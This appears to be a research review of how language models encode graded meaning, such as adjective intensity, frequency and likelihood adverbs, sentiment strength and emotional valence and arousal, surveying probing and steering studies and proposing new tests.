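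This counts against a strict reading of "pure", but the test is harsh. An adjective of medium intensity could also be at right angles to the vector. The zero point is arbitrary too, because activations often share a large common component that shifts all the projections. A vector could fail this test and still order warm, hot and scorching correctly.

The intensity vector may also partly reflect formality. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (2024) used "terrible" and "disastrous" as one pair for an axis from informal to formal, and "strong" and "powerful" as one pair for an axis from simple to complex. In both pairs, the second word could easily be read as the more extreme one. None of the studies that ranked adjectives compared the intensity vector with ratings of formality.

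### Word frequency as a rival explanation

Rarity cannot explain all of the vector's success, although extreme adjectives are usually rarer than mild ones. Treating the rarer word as the more intense one orders 46 of the 61 Wilkinson pairs correctly, while the vector orders 56 correctly. The vector must therefore be right on at least 10 of the 15 pairs in which the more intense word is more common. By the same reasoning, it correctly orders at least 44 of the 130 Crowd pairs that frequency gets wrong. The word frequencies come from Google's data, and those in BERT's training text may differ.

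Frequency may still contribute to the result. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias*, trained static vectors on Wikipedia after shuffling all its words, which destroys meaning but keeps word frequencies. The first two principal components of these vectors still varied with word frequency.

They also showed how word frequency can distort a comparison between two words. They measured how much closer other words were to "she" than to "he", then deleted sentences containing "he" until "he" was much rarer. In one type of static vector, "war" and "battle" then came out as more female than "hostess", because common words had moved towards the more common "she". "Good" is about 28 times as common as "awesome", so subtracting one vector from the other could similarly separate common words from rare ones.

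*Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) found that training frequency distorts similarities between context-dependent vectors, such as BERT's activations, as well as static ones. However, *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found a frequency direction in the part of BERT that turns activations into predictions, and the activations entering that part were almost at right angles to it, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.08. This makes one simple version of the frequency explanation less likely, but another direction could still encode how rare the word being read is.

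The problem remains in current models. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied the unembedding matrix, which has one row of numbers per token and turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. They used least squares to find a single vector d such that

wₜ · d ≈ log pₜ + constant,

where wₜ is the row for token t and pₜ is the token's frequency. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so a good fit is not guaranteed, and in untrained models the fit was poor. It was good in trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models.

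Subtracting the row for a mild adjective from the row for an extreme one gives

(w_extreme − w_mild) · d ≈ log(p_extreme / p_mild).

With Google's counts for "awesome" and "good", the right-hand side is log(10/276) ≈ −3.3. A difference vector made from these rows would therefore measurably reflect the difference in word frequency. This may not hold for activations in earlier layers. A useful control would be to find a frequency direction at the layer under study, remove that component from the intensity vector, and rank the adjectives again.

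Controlling for word frequency might also remove information about intensity. If extreme words are rarer because speakers seldom need them, intensity and frequency are related in the language itself. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that frequency influences word vectors throughout training, but its method could not separate frequency from some of the other factors. For adjectives, the cleanest test is to score only pairs in which the more extreme word is at least as common as the milder one.

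### Layers and sentences

In BERT's base version, which has 12 layers, accuracy with the "awesome" minus "good" vector improved after layer 3 and peaked in one of the last four layers. However, the DeMelo vector worked best at layer 12 on Crowd and at layer 6 on Wilkinson. A single pair changes accuracy on Wilkinson by 1.6 percentage points, so the choice of layer may partly reflect noise.

The choice of sentences mattered little. With ten random sentences per scale, the DeMelo vector scored 0.739 on Crowd and 0.918 on Wilkinson, the same as with selected sentences. Using one selected sentence instead of ten lowered the score of "awesome" minus "good" on Crowd from 0.709 to 0.682.

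Garí Soler and Apidianaki offer two explanations. BERT may store a word's usual intensity regardless of the sentence, or the random sentences may mostly use adjectives in their most common sense. The experiment's design may also contribute. Every adjective on a scale appears in the same sentences, so much of a sentence's effect is the same for all of them. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the position of "hot" changes when the word describes a drink, a topic or a person.

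### Other languages and larger models

For *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking*, translators rendered DeMelo and Wilkinson into French, Spanish and Greek, and the researchers built a separate vector in a BERT-type model for each language. The table shows the pairwise accuracy of the better of two vectors, one from the translation of "perfect" minus "good" and the other from the other collection:

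| Language | DeMelo, vector | DeMelo, frequency | Wilkinson, vector | Wilkinson, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.651 | 0.575 | 0.918 | 0.754 |
| French | 0.610 | 0.602 | 0.642 | 0.567 |
| Spanish | 0.670 | 0.585 | 0.814 | 0.576 |
| Greek | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.750 | 0.676 |

The method works well in Spanish, but on the larger collection it barely beats frequency in French and does worse than it in Greek. French has more ties, which lowers its scores. On DeMelo, the best layers were 2 and 3 in the Greek and French models but 7 and 9 in the Spanish one, so the late peak in English BERT is not a general rule.

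Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024), in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity*, repeated the experiment with two sizes of BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar model from Facebook. They also tried a stranger input, which simply listed all the adjectives on a scale, such as "good great wonderful awesome", in ten random orders. The Crowd scores with a DeMelo vector were as follows:

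| Model | Parameters | Ordinary sentences | Lists of adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 0.731 | 0.727 |
| RoBERTa-base | 123 million | 0.645 | 0.748 |
| RoBERTa-large | 354 million | 0.682 | 0.752 |

Static vectors scored 0.685, so RoBERTa had no advantage over them with ordinary sentences. Listing adjectives together raised RoBERTa's scores by 7 to 10 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that the contrast between adjectives makes their intensities clearer, as it does for people. But in a list, a word's activation can also depend on the adjectives next to it, so the positions measured there may not exist when the word appears alone.

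Lin and colleagues also tested whether activations show which scale an adjective belongs to. They added the activations for the mildest and most extreme adjectives on each scale, and in BERT-large the correct sum was almost always the closest to a Wilkinson adjective. This fits well with using the difference for intensity. For a mild activation a and an extreme one c,

(c + a) · (c − a) = |c|² − |a|²,

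so the sum and the difference are at right angles whenever the two activations have the same length. One can then read the topic of a scale along the sum and the degree along the difference.

Lin and colleagues tested larger models only through their behaviour, by checking whether a model preferred phrases such as "good but not awesome" to "awesome but not good". OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 0.739 on Crowd and 0.852 on Wilkinson, while Falcon-7B, a much larger model than BERT, scored only 0.567 and 0.623. We cannot tell from these scores whether GPT-4 has an intensity direction, and its activations are not public.

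A model can represent the order of scalar adjectives without drawing the same inferences from it as people do. People usually infer "not certain" from "it is likely", but seldom infer "not excellent" from "it is good". When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether such inferences followed, it answered no at least 90% of the time. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that the probabilities Qwen models assigned to such inferences varied relatively little across scalar expressions.

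### Current models and the missing intervention

Recent work on larger open models has mostly studied axes between opposites. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built 28 such axes from the input word vectors of Google's Gemma 3 models, averaging ten antonym pairs for each axis. The positions of 301 words on these axes correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used activations from the middle layers of Llama 3 models, with 360 words and 32 axes. The correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

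These graded positions agree with people's judgments of how soft or beautiful something is, but the axes measure polarity rather than intensity. Subtracting "terrible" from "great" should largely cancel intensity, because both words are intense. Subtracting "good" from "awesome" should largely cancel polarity, because both are positive. The rated words also include nouns such as "army" and "city", and the studies do not test whether "gorgeous" comes after "pretty" and "beautiful". *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) is closer to the subject because it includes a mild-to-strong concept, with "warm" and "hot" as the example, but two words cannot show whether "scorching" would come next.

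Kozlowski and Boutyline shifted the activation for a word such as "piano" along an axis by a third of the activation's length, then compared the probabilities that the model would call it "soft" or "hard". Moving a word towards "beautiful" also changed its ratings on other axes, more strongly for axes that pointed in similar directions. The effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion-parameter one. The experiment used only one step size in each direction, so it does not show whether larger shifts produce proportionately larger changes.

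No published experiment appears to have moved an adjective's activation along a mild-to-extreme vector and checked whether the model's output becomes more or less extreme. Garí Soler and Apidianaki only measured positions, as did Lin and colleagues. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) shifted sentence activations towards readings such as "not all", but did so after extracting them from the model. A direct test could add increasing multiples of the intensity vector to the activation of "warm" in a sentence about bathwater, then ask the model to estimate the temperature. If the model uses the vector as a scale, the estimates should rise steadily, and adding a vector of equal length along a frequency direction should raise them much less.

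## Words for frequency and degree such as rarely, often and slightly

Adjectives such as "warm" and "scorching" have their own places on a scale of temperature. An adverb of degree, such as "slightly" or "extremely", changes the place of the adjective that follows it. Bylinina, Tikhonov and Garmash (2021), in *Old BERT, New Tricks*, explain that Mary can be much shorter if she only has to count as "somewhat tall" rather than "extremely tall". Such adverbs can be ordered by the height needed for each to apply, although none of them specifies a particular height.

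Adverbs of frequency and likelihood do not change the degree an adjective expresses. "The water is often hot" describes the share of occasions when it is hot, on a scale from never to always, while "the water is probably hot" expresses the speaker's confidence. Lorge and Pierrehumbert (2023), in *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky*, point out that these scales combine freely with degree, as in "often slightly angry".

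### Adverbs as operations

Suppose "good" is at 1 and "bad" is at −1 on a sentiment axis, and "extremely" doubles the value of the word that follows it. "Extremely good" is then at 2 and "extremely bad" is at −2. The adverb raises one value and lowers the other, so adding a fixed amount along the sentiment axis can't reproduce its effect. Adding an intensity vector, like the one for adjectives, might reproduce it.

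Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, trained a small recurrent network on an invented language in which each word had a value between −2 and 2. One modifier doubled the value of the next word, and another reversed the sign of the next four. The network stored the running total as a position along a line. The modifiers moved the network's state off that line, which changed how much the next word shifted the total.

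Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found the same mechanism in a network trained on Yelp reviews. Two principal components, chosen to be at right angles to the sentiment line, explained 96.2% of the variance in the states that followed modifiers. In the plane formed by these components, words like "extremely" were in one part and words like "not" in another. When the researchers removed the plane from the network's state at every step, the network stopped processing modifiers properly but could still add up sentiment. A search for "extremely" on the sentiment line of such a network would miss most of what the word does. Transformers process context differently, so they may not use the same mechanism.

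The shifts may also be small. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) reports human ratings in which most degree adverbs changed the sentiment of a phrase only slightly and not very consistently.

### Ranking adverbs from activations

Lorge and Pierrehumbert studied 24 adverbs, which they ordered themselves with the help of dictionary definitions and semantic theory:

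| Kind | Order from low to high |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | maybe = perhaps = possibly, arguably, probably, actually, certainly, definitely |
| Frequency | never, occasionally, sometimes, often, generally, usually, frequently, always |
| Degree | hardly, slightly, basically, pretty, quite, very, really, completely |

Some of these placements are debatable. Many people would put "frequently" below "usually", and "basically" is an odd word for a scale of degree.

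One of their methods is the difference vector used for adjectives, drawn here from the lowest adverb to the highest. Another fits the idea of an operation better. It subtracts an adjective's activation without the adverb from its activation with the adverb, then compares this change with the same difference vector, averaging over 40 adjectives. The table gives Spearman's rho with the expected order:

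| Adverbs | Measured on | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | the adverb | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Likelihood | the change in the adjective | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Frequency | the adverb | 0.14 | −0.07 | −0.46 |
| Frequency | the change in the adjective | 0.68 | 0.78 | −0.32 |
| Degree | the adverb | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Degree | the change in the adjective | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

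Both methods recover the order of the likelihood adverbs well in every model. The order of the frequency adverbs is almost absent from the adverbs' own activations, but in both BERT models it appears in their effect on the adjective. For degree adverbs, measuring the effect on the adjective barely helps in two models and gives worse results in BERT-base, although one would expect it to help most here because degree adverbs modify the adjective's meaning directly.

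Building the axis from the two end words also raises the first method's scores, as it usually does. With eight words, rho would average 0.58 even if the middle six fell in random order, so the scores for degree adverbs are weak evidence of a scale. The paper also reports pairwise accuracies of only 0.53 to 0.64 for the second method. These are lower than the correlations imply, and the paper doesn't explain why.

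### Filling in the missing adverb

Lorge and Pierrehumbert also tested the models' predictions by hiding the adverb in 960 passages from political posts on Reddit and checking whether the model gave the original adverb a higher probability than "not". RoBERTa had the best results, with 52% for frequency, 57% for likelihood and 67% for degree. BERT-large scored 36%, 33% and 53%. One user wrote that slavery "was not moral but it was certainly legal", and BERT's top prediction in place of "certainly" was "not".

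The models tended to guess common words, above all "not" and "very", whatever the original word was. They were not specifically confusing neighbours such as "often" and "usually", or most of their wrong guesses would have been adverbs of the same kind. People would probably do badly on the test too, because it is seldom possible to tell from a post whether its author wrote "often" or "usually". The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the models represent what the adverbs mean.

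This explanation applies less well to a task in *oLMpics* (2019). Models had to complete general statements, such as one about whether rhinoceroses have fur, with "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always". "Rarely" and "often" were the right answer in 19% of the training data, but the models chose them in less than 1% of examples and almost always answered "never", "sometimes" or "always".

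Lorge and Pierrehumbert's third task tested inferences such as "If it is often cold, then it is at least ___ cold", where "sometimes" is correct but "always" is not. BERT-large was right 35% of the time and RoBERTa 42%, largely because both kept filling in "not". When negations were ignored, both reached 88%. This figure overstates how well they draw these inferences, because the right answer in half of the sentences is a word high on the scale. Those words tend to be common, so a preference for common words can also produce right answers.

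The wording of the sentence mattered enormously. Both of these sentences need a word stronger than "quite":

| Sentence | BERT-large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| If it is ___ blue, then it is at least quite blue. | 1% | 0% |
| If it is at most quite blue, then it is not ___ blue. | 93% | 92% |

A model that computed its answers from the adverbs' positions should do about equally well on both. OpenAI's GPT-3 did not do much better, scoring 43% on a sample of the sentences. All these models are now old, so we cannot infer from their failures what current models can do.

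### Ten intensity words turned into numbers

More recently, Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested how a model acts on such words instead of how it fills in missing words. Tabach told Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend "slightly more time on innovation" and had it set the share of time with a software tool. Tabach tested ten adverbs, with 30 runs each, and ordered them in six tiers from "slightly" and "marginally" up to "drastically" and "dramatically".

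The ten words produced only five distinct medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50% in every run. The stronger words gave 60 to 70%, with "drastically" and "dramatically" both at 70%. Spearman's rho between tier and output was 0.845. Oddly, "moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly". Tabach suggests the model may treat it as an instruction to keep things moderate.

The model may treat the four weakest words as synonyms, or 50% may be its default response to a request for more. Tabach did not test the instruction without an adverb, so the results can't distinguish these explanations. Tabach also did not compare the model with people, who might not agree on whether "mildly" is more than "marginally".

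Tabach then gave the model the current share of time and asked it to increase that share "slightly", "considerably" and so on. At starting shares of 0 to 10%, rho rose above 0.91. At 0% and 5%, the strong words produced a share about 40 percentage points higher than the weak ones. This gap shrank to 5 points at 50%, and at 75% all ten words produced a share of 80%.

At 89%, the model sometimes took no action, and its responses did not change smoothly with the strength of the word. The five weakest words always led to a small increase. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" never led to action, and "dramatically" did so in one run out of 30. "Drastically" led to action in 28 runs, with a median of 91.2%. More random sampling made the outputs more varied but did not restore the missing distinctions.

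The same word produced very different changes depending on how much room there was for change, much as the standard for "tall" depends on what it describes. The experiment covers one model and one task, so the numbers may not carry over to others.

### Words for likelihood and quantity

Words for likelihood are easier to check because people have given numbers for them. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists median human judgments of 5% for "highly unlikely", 20% for "unlikely", 70% for "likely" and 90% for "highly likely". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models for the probability expressed by each of 11 such terms. The models' averages put the terms in the same order as people did. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. People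 also disagree with each other about this word.

A model can put these words in the right order but space them wrongly. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used the numerical values people give to 115 expressions to predict when a model's answers were correct. This worked better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, but often worse than standard measures of uncertainty. Predictions improved when they instead learned each expression's value from how often the model was right when using it. A model may therefore give "likely" a sensible number when asked, yet use the word for answers that are right much more or less often than that.

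Models also differ in how well they preserve the order of quantifiers. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people in most of the languages tested used "a few", "some", "many" and "most" for increasing proportions. OpenAI's o4-mini kept this order, but GLM-4.6V used "some" and "many" for overlapping proportions and rarely chose "many".

### Why outputs and activations can disagree

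All these results for current models come from outputs, and a coarse output can hide a finer internal order. For example, if "slightly", "mildly" and "somewhat" have positions 1, 1.2 and 1.4, and the model rounds to the nearest familiar percentage, all three could come out as 50%. Tabach's results are consistent with this, since the model separated the words better when a low starting share left it more room to do so. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) makes a related point about the magnitude of numbers.

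A model can also produce ordered outputs without an ordered direction shared by all the words. For example, it could have learned from published surveys, as separate facts, that "likely" goes with 70% and "unlikely" with 20%. How well outputs reflect a model's representations also depends on the task. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) found that, across eight models, forced choices between words matched the geometry of activations much better than free word associations did.

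In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B stories in which a pencil either must be in the blue box or only might be. They used a transcoder, a network that rewrites part of a model's computation in terms of a few active features, to find 20 features that pushed the model towards "might" and "could". They then amplified these features in 34 cases where the model had wrongly sounded certain. Amplifying them 1.5 times corrected 23 cases, and amplifying them 2.5 times corrected 32.

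When the model had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 instead, tripling the same features moved only 1 of 241 overconfident answers below 5. The average score fell steadily but by a negligible amount, because the model initially gave "5" a probability of about 95%. Someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the features had no effect.

### Interventions on expressed uncertainty

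Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a steering test for likelihood words in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They subtracted a model's average activations on questions it answered confidently from its average activations on questions it answered with doubt. Adding the resulting direction made answers sound less certain and subtracting it made them sound more certain, with larger effects for larger multiples. Another language model scored how uncertain the answers sounded. The effect held in three models, and a direction from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets. The experiment shows graded control over the uncertainty of a whole answer, but does not test whether "possibly", "probably" and "certainly" lie in order along the direction.

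Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied the likelihood of events themselves. They built difference vectors between sentences about probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events. From the positions of new sentences along three such vectors in Gemma-2-9B, a simple classifier estimated how many people would call an event possible:

| Event | Estimate from activations | People |
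|---|---|---|
| staying awake for 5 hours | 94% | 100% |
| staying awake for 5 days | 67% | 53% |
| staying awake for 5 years | 25% | 5% |

The model's probability for each sentence barely distinguished the three. Models evidently represent degrees of plausibility, but these sentences contain no adverbs of likelihood, so it is unclear whether adding "probably" moves a sentence along the same vectors.

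### A test for frequency adverbs

No published study seems to have tried such an intervention on frequency adverbs or quantifiers, for example by finding a direction from "never" to "always" in a current model and changing a word's position along it.

Frequency adverbs would suit such a test well. "Never" and "always" were both more common than "sometimes" and "often" in Lorge and Pierrehumbert's data, so a direction that tracked only how common a word is would put the two ends of the scale together. The experiment could use sentences such as "The shop is rarely closed on Mondays" and read the activation at the end of the sentence, when the model may have combined the adverb with the other words. Researchers would find a direction using some of the adverbs and test it on others, including one from an end of the scale.

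Researchers could then compare "rarely closed" with "often open". The adverbs are far apart in frequency, but the two phrases describe a similar share of Mondays. The sentences should be close together along the direction if it represents that share, and far apart if it represents only the adverb.

Finally, researchers would move the activation for "rarely closed" towards "always closed" in small steps, asking the model at each step how many of the next 100 Mondays the shop will be closed. As in the bathwater test proposed for adjectives, a steady rise in the answers would suggest that the model uses the direction as a scale. Steps of the same length along a random direction or a direction for negation would serve as controls. Researchers should also record the probabilities of the different answers, because the model can give the same number at several steps even when those probabilities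 change.

Degree adverbs are best studied by measuring how they change the adjective's representation. "Very" should move "hot" up and "cold" down a temperature axis, and move both up an intensity axis. "Slightly" should move each word the opposite way on both axes.

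## Sentiment strength and emotional intensity

Sentiment, or how positive or negative a word or text is, has a strength as well as a polarity. A model could represent strength as distance along the axis from negative to positive, or as a position on a second axis that runs from mild to strong whatever the polarity. It could also do both, as in this invented example:

| Word | Polarity axis | Strength axis |
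|---|---|---|
| terrible | −2 | 2 |
| bad | −1 | 1 |
| okay | 0 | 0 |
| good | 1 | 1 |
| awesome | 2 | 2 |

Strength here is the absolute value of polarity, so the second axis adds no information. It could still be useful to the model, because no linear readout of the polarity axis gives strength. "Terrible" and "awesome" are both strong but are at opposite ends of that axis, and the correlation between the two columns is zero.

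### Finding a sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models in 2023, and a lot of later work builds on theirs. Their prompts described a reviewer who either found a movie incredible and enjoyed it or found it horrible and hated it, and ended with "This movie is" for the model to complete. They tried five ways of finding the direction: the difference of averages, the first principal component, a logistic probe, distributed alignment search (DAS) and k-means. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without using labels, and the direction runs from the centre of one cluster to the centre of the other.

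The methods' close agreement is weak evidence about degree, because the gap between clearly good and clearly bad adjectives can dominate every method's result.

To test whether the models used these directions, Tigges and colleagues patched positions along them between positive and negative texts. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for a positive answer minus its score for a negative one. Some of the texts were template reviews with new adjectives. Others were phrases from real film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The table gives the results for Pythia-1.4b at the best layer, where 100% is the effect of switching the sentiment completely:

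| Direction | Effect, template reviews | Effect, real reviews | Answers flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, one dimension | 109.8% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| DAS, two dimensions | 110.4% | 42.8% | 49.0% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 110.2% | 35.9% | 39.4% |
| Logistic probe | 71.1% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Difference of averages | 73.9% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 62.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
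| Random | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Even the best direction had less than half of the full effect on real reviews, but it is more surprising that it worked on them at all, since it came from a handful of words in one template.

Extra dimensions made DAS worse on real reviews, which suggests that one dimension is enough to switch between positive and negative. This result doesn't rule out a second dimension for strength. DAS was trained only to flip answers between positive and negative, so a dimension that separates "good" from "awesome" would not have helped.

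### Removing the direction

Another way to test whether a model uses a direction is to remove it. Tigges and colleagues took real reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly and removed the DAS direction from every token at every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

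As with patching, a random direction is a weak control. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used a stricter one. They found directions for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, in two small Qwen2.5 models. Using only the positions along these directions, they could classify tweets as positive or negative with 89% and 91% accuracy. They then removed the space spanned by the eight directions and compared the resulting loss with the loss from removing a random space, adjusting the removal so that both changed the activations by the same amount.

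Removing the emotion space reduced accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing the random space did. On film reviews, the difference was about 0.6 points in both models and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

These results do not directly contradict the 76% figure. Khan and colleagues intervened at one layer instead of all of them, and matching the size of the change can mean removing only part of the emotion component. The results do show that sentiment can be easy to read from a set of directions even if the model's answers depend on those directions only slightly more than on others.

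### Strength or only polarity?

None of these tests checks whether "awesome" lies further along the sentiment axis than "good". Tigges and colleagues found their directions using two classes and collapsed the treebank's finer labels into positive and negative, so they also did not test whether very positive reviews lie further along the axis than mildly positive ones.

They divided the full length of the axis in GPT-2 small into 20 equal intervals, sampled 20 tokens from each, and had GPT-4 label every token as positive, neutral or negative. Negative words dominated one end and positive words the other, but neutral words filled a wide stretch in the middle, so sentiment did not change gradually along the axis.

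Tigges and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The directions for different features then cannot all be at right angles, so a word with no sentiment can have a small projection onto the sentiment axis because of its other features. This makes degree hard to measure, because a mild word such as "decent" may have the same projection as a neutral word. The three labels were also too coarse to show an order among positive words.

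A steering experiment seems to provide stronger evidence that the sentiment direction represents degrees. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the start of an enthusiastic movie review and added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The completions gradually became more negative, and were extremely negative by a coefficient of −17. However, a gradual change could also come from a mixture of two extremes. If steering raises the chance of "terrible" from 10% to 90% and lowers the chance of "great" by the same amount, average sentiment falls smoothly even though the model never expresses a moderate opinion.

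*Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test against continuous ratings. The researchers used a model that turns a sentence into a single vector and does not generate text. People had rated 6,300 sentences from hymns, fairy tales, prose and poetry on a scale of 1 to 9. To find a sentiment direction, the researchers subtracted the average vector for 168 sentences rated 3 or lower from the average for 204 sentences rated 7 or higher. They then tested the direction on the remaining sentences, about nine in ten of which had ratings between 3 and 7.

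Spearman's rho between position and rating was 0.66. This is a good result, since individual raters agreed at only 0.63. It shows that a direction built from extremes can help rank the sentences in between. Much of the correlation may still come from coarse differences, because a standard sentiment classifier whose scores clustered around negative, neutral and positive reached 0.60 on the same sentences. The study does not report a half-scale test, which would measure how well the direction ranks positive sentences among themselves.

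### Negation and punctuation

A word's position on the sentiment axis can change as the model processes its context. In GPT-2 small, "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" is on the negative side at layer 1 and on the positive side by layer 10. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 negated words and found that between 78% and 100% of them changed sides, depending on the method used to find the direction.

The methods differed much more in how far the words moved. The median flip was 107% with the DAS direction, roughly a mirror image, but only 44% with the first principal component. The difference matters because negation in English rarely produces a mirror image. "Not terrible" is faint praise, much weaker than "awesome", so an axis that tracks strength should put it only slightly above the middle. The 27 examples cannot show whether the models do this, because the result depends on the choice of direction.

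Models also store sentiment on tokens that have none themselves, such as commas and full stops. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b a text in which one person hates parties and another loves them, and the model had to predict how one of them would feel about an invitation. They then swapped the information that later tokens could draw from these phrases. Swapping it at the words before the commas reduced the logit difference by 38%, and swapping it at the commas alone reduced it by 37%. When they inserted 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, swapping had a 15% larger effect at the full stop ending the phrase than at the phrase itself.

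In real reviews, removing the sentiment direction only at commas also lowered accuracy by 18 points, almost half of the loss from removing it everywhere. The activation at a comma could reflect the combined meaning of a preceding phrase such as "slightly disappointing", whereas the activation at "slightly" cannot reflect the word that follows. Studies that measure degree only at the adjective or adverb may therefore miss a graded representation.

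The directions from template reviews worked best on real reviews in layers near the middle of the models. Tigges and colleagues speculate that this is where the models form the more abstract concept of sentiment.

### Tone and audience around a shared direction

A direction can be the same across many kinds of text and still capture only a small part of each difference in sentiment. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, showed this with 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. They had GPT-4o describe each event with a good and a bad outcome in eight styles: four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four styles for different audiences, such as specialists or children.

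In one experiment, the activation for the negative version of each event and style was subtracted from the activation for the positive version. Averaging these differences over some events gave a shared sentiment direction. The average differences for new events pointed almost the same way, with median cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975 across models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

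For a typical single pair, however, the shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Even at 30%, removing the shared direction would leave about 84% of the difference's length, since √(1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.84. The averages agree so well because averaging cancels much of what varies between events and styles.

A simple classifier could recover the tone or audience of new texts from the remainder better than it could with shuffled labels, so the remainder was not just noise. Du and colleagues also steered Llama with the parts of the remainder that differed by tone. In 92.8% of blind comparisons, judges chose the steered text as the better match for the intended tone, and 98.7% of the outputs kept the requested polarity.

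Two of the tones, enthusiastic and restrained, are close to strong and mild, so it seems possible to make praise or criticism sound more intense without moving it along the shared sentiment direction. The study did not collect strength ratings, so we cannot tell how much of the effect was intensity and how much was style.

### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions with two numbers, valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (from calm to excited). Rage and sadness are both unpleasant, but rage has much higher arousal. Valence is close to sentiment polarity. Arousal is one kind of intensity, but it differs from sentiment strength because despair can be extremely unpleasant and still low in arousal.

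The largest study of these axes in a language model is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026). They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character who feels that emotion. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed the directions along which activations on emotionally neutral text varied most.

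They then computed the principal components of the 171 vectors, without using any ratings. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The second accounted for 15% and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Both correlations cover only the 45 emotions that people had rated. Together, the two components account for less than half of the variance, so an emotion's vector contains much more than its valence and arousal.

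Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, repeated the analysis with new stories in six of Google's Gemma 2 models. The tuned versions have had further training to follow instructions. The table gives correlations with human ratings:

| Gemma 2 model | Valence, first component | Arousal, second component |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, base | 0.711 | 0.499 |
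| 2 billion parameters, tuned | 0.764 | 0.363 |
| 9 billion parameters, base | 0.715 | 0.577 |
| 9 billion parameters, tuned | 0.777 | 0.554 |
| 27 billion parameters, base | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| 27 billion parameters, tuned | 0.772 | 0.578 |

The correlations for valence are stable across the six models. Those for arousal are weaker in every model and vary more. They appear to be stronger in larger models and slightly weaker after tuning, but 45 emotions are too few to be sure. Hollowell estimates the standard error of a difference between two such correlations at about 0.14, and the changes from tuning were all smaller than the threshold set in advance.

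As the base models grew, the first component's share of the variance fell from 31.6% to 26.7%, but its correlation with valence hardly changed. Larger models seem to distinguish emotions in more ways without losing the main axis.

The result also holds with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), emotion-related features in a Gemma model and a Llama model predicted people's valence and arousal ratings of English and Chinese words.

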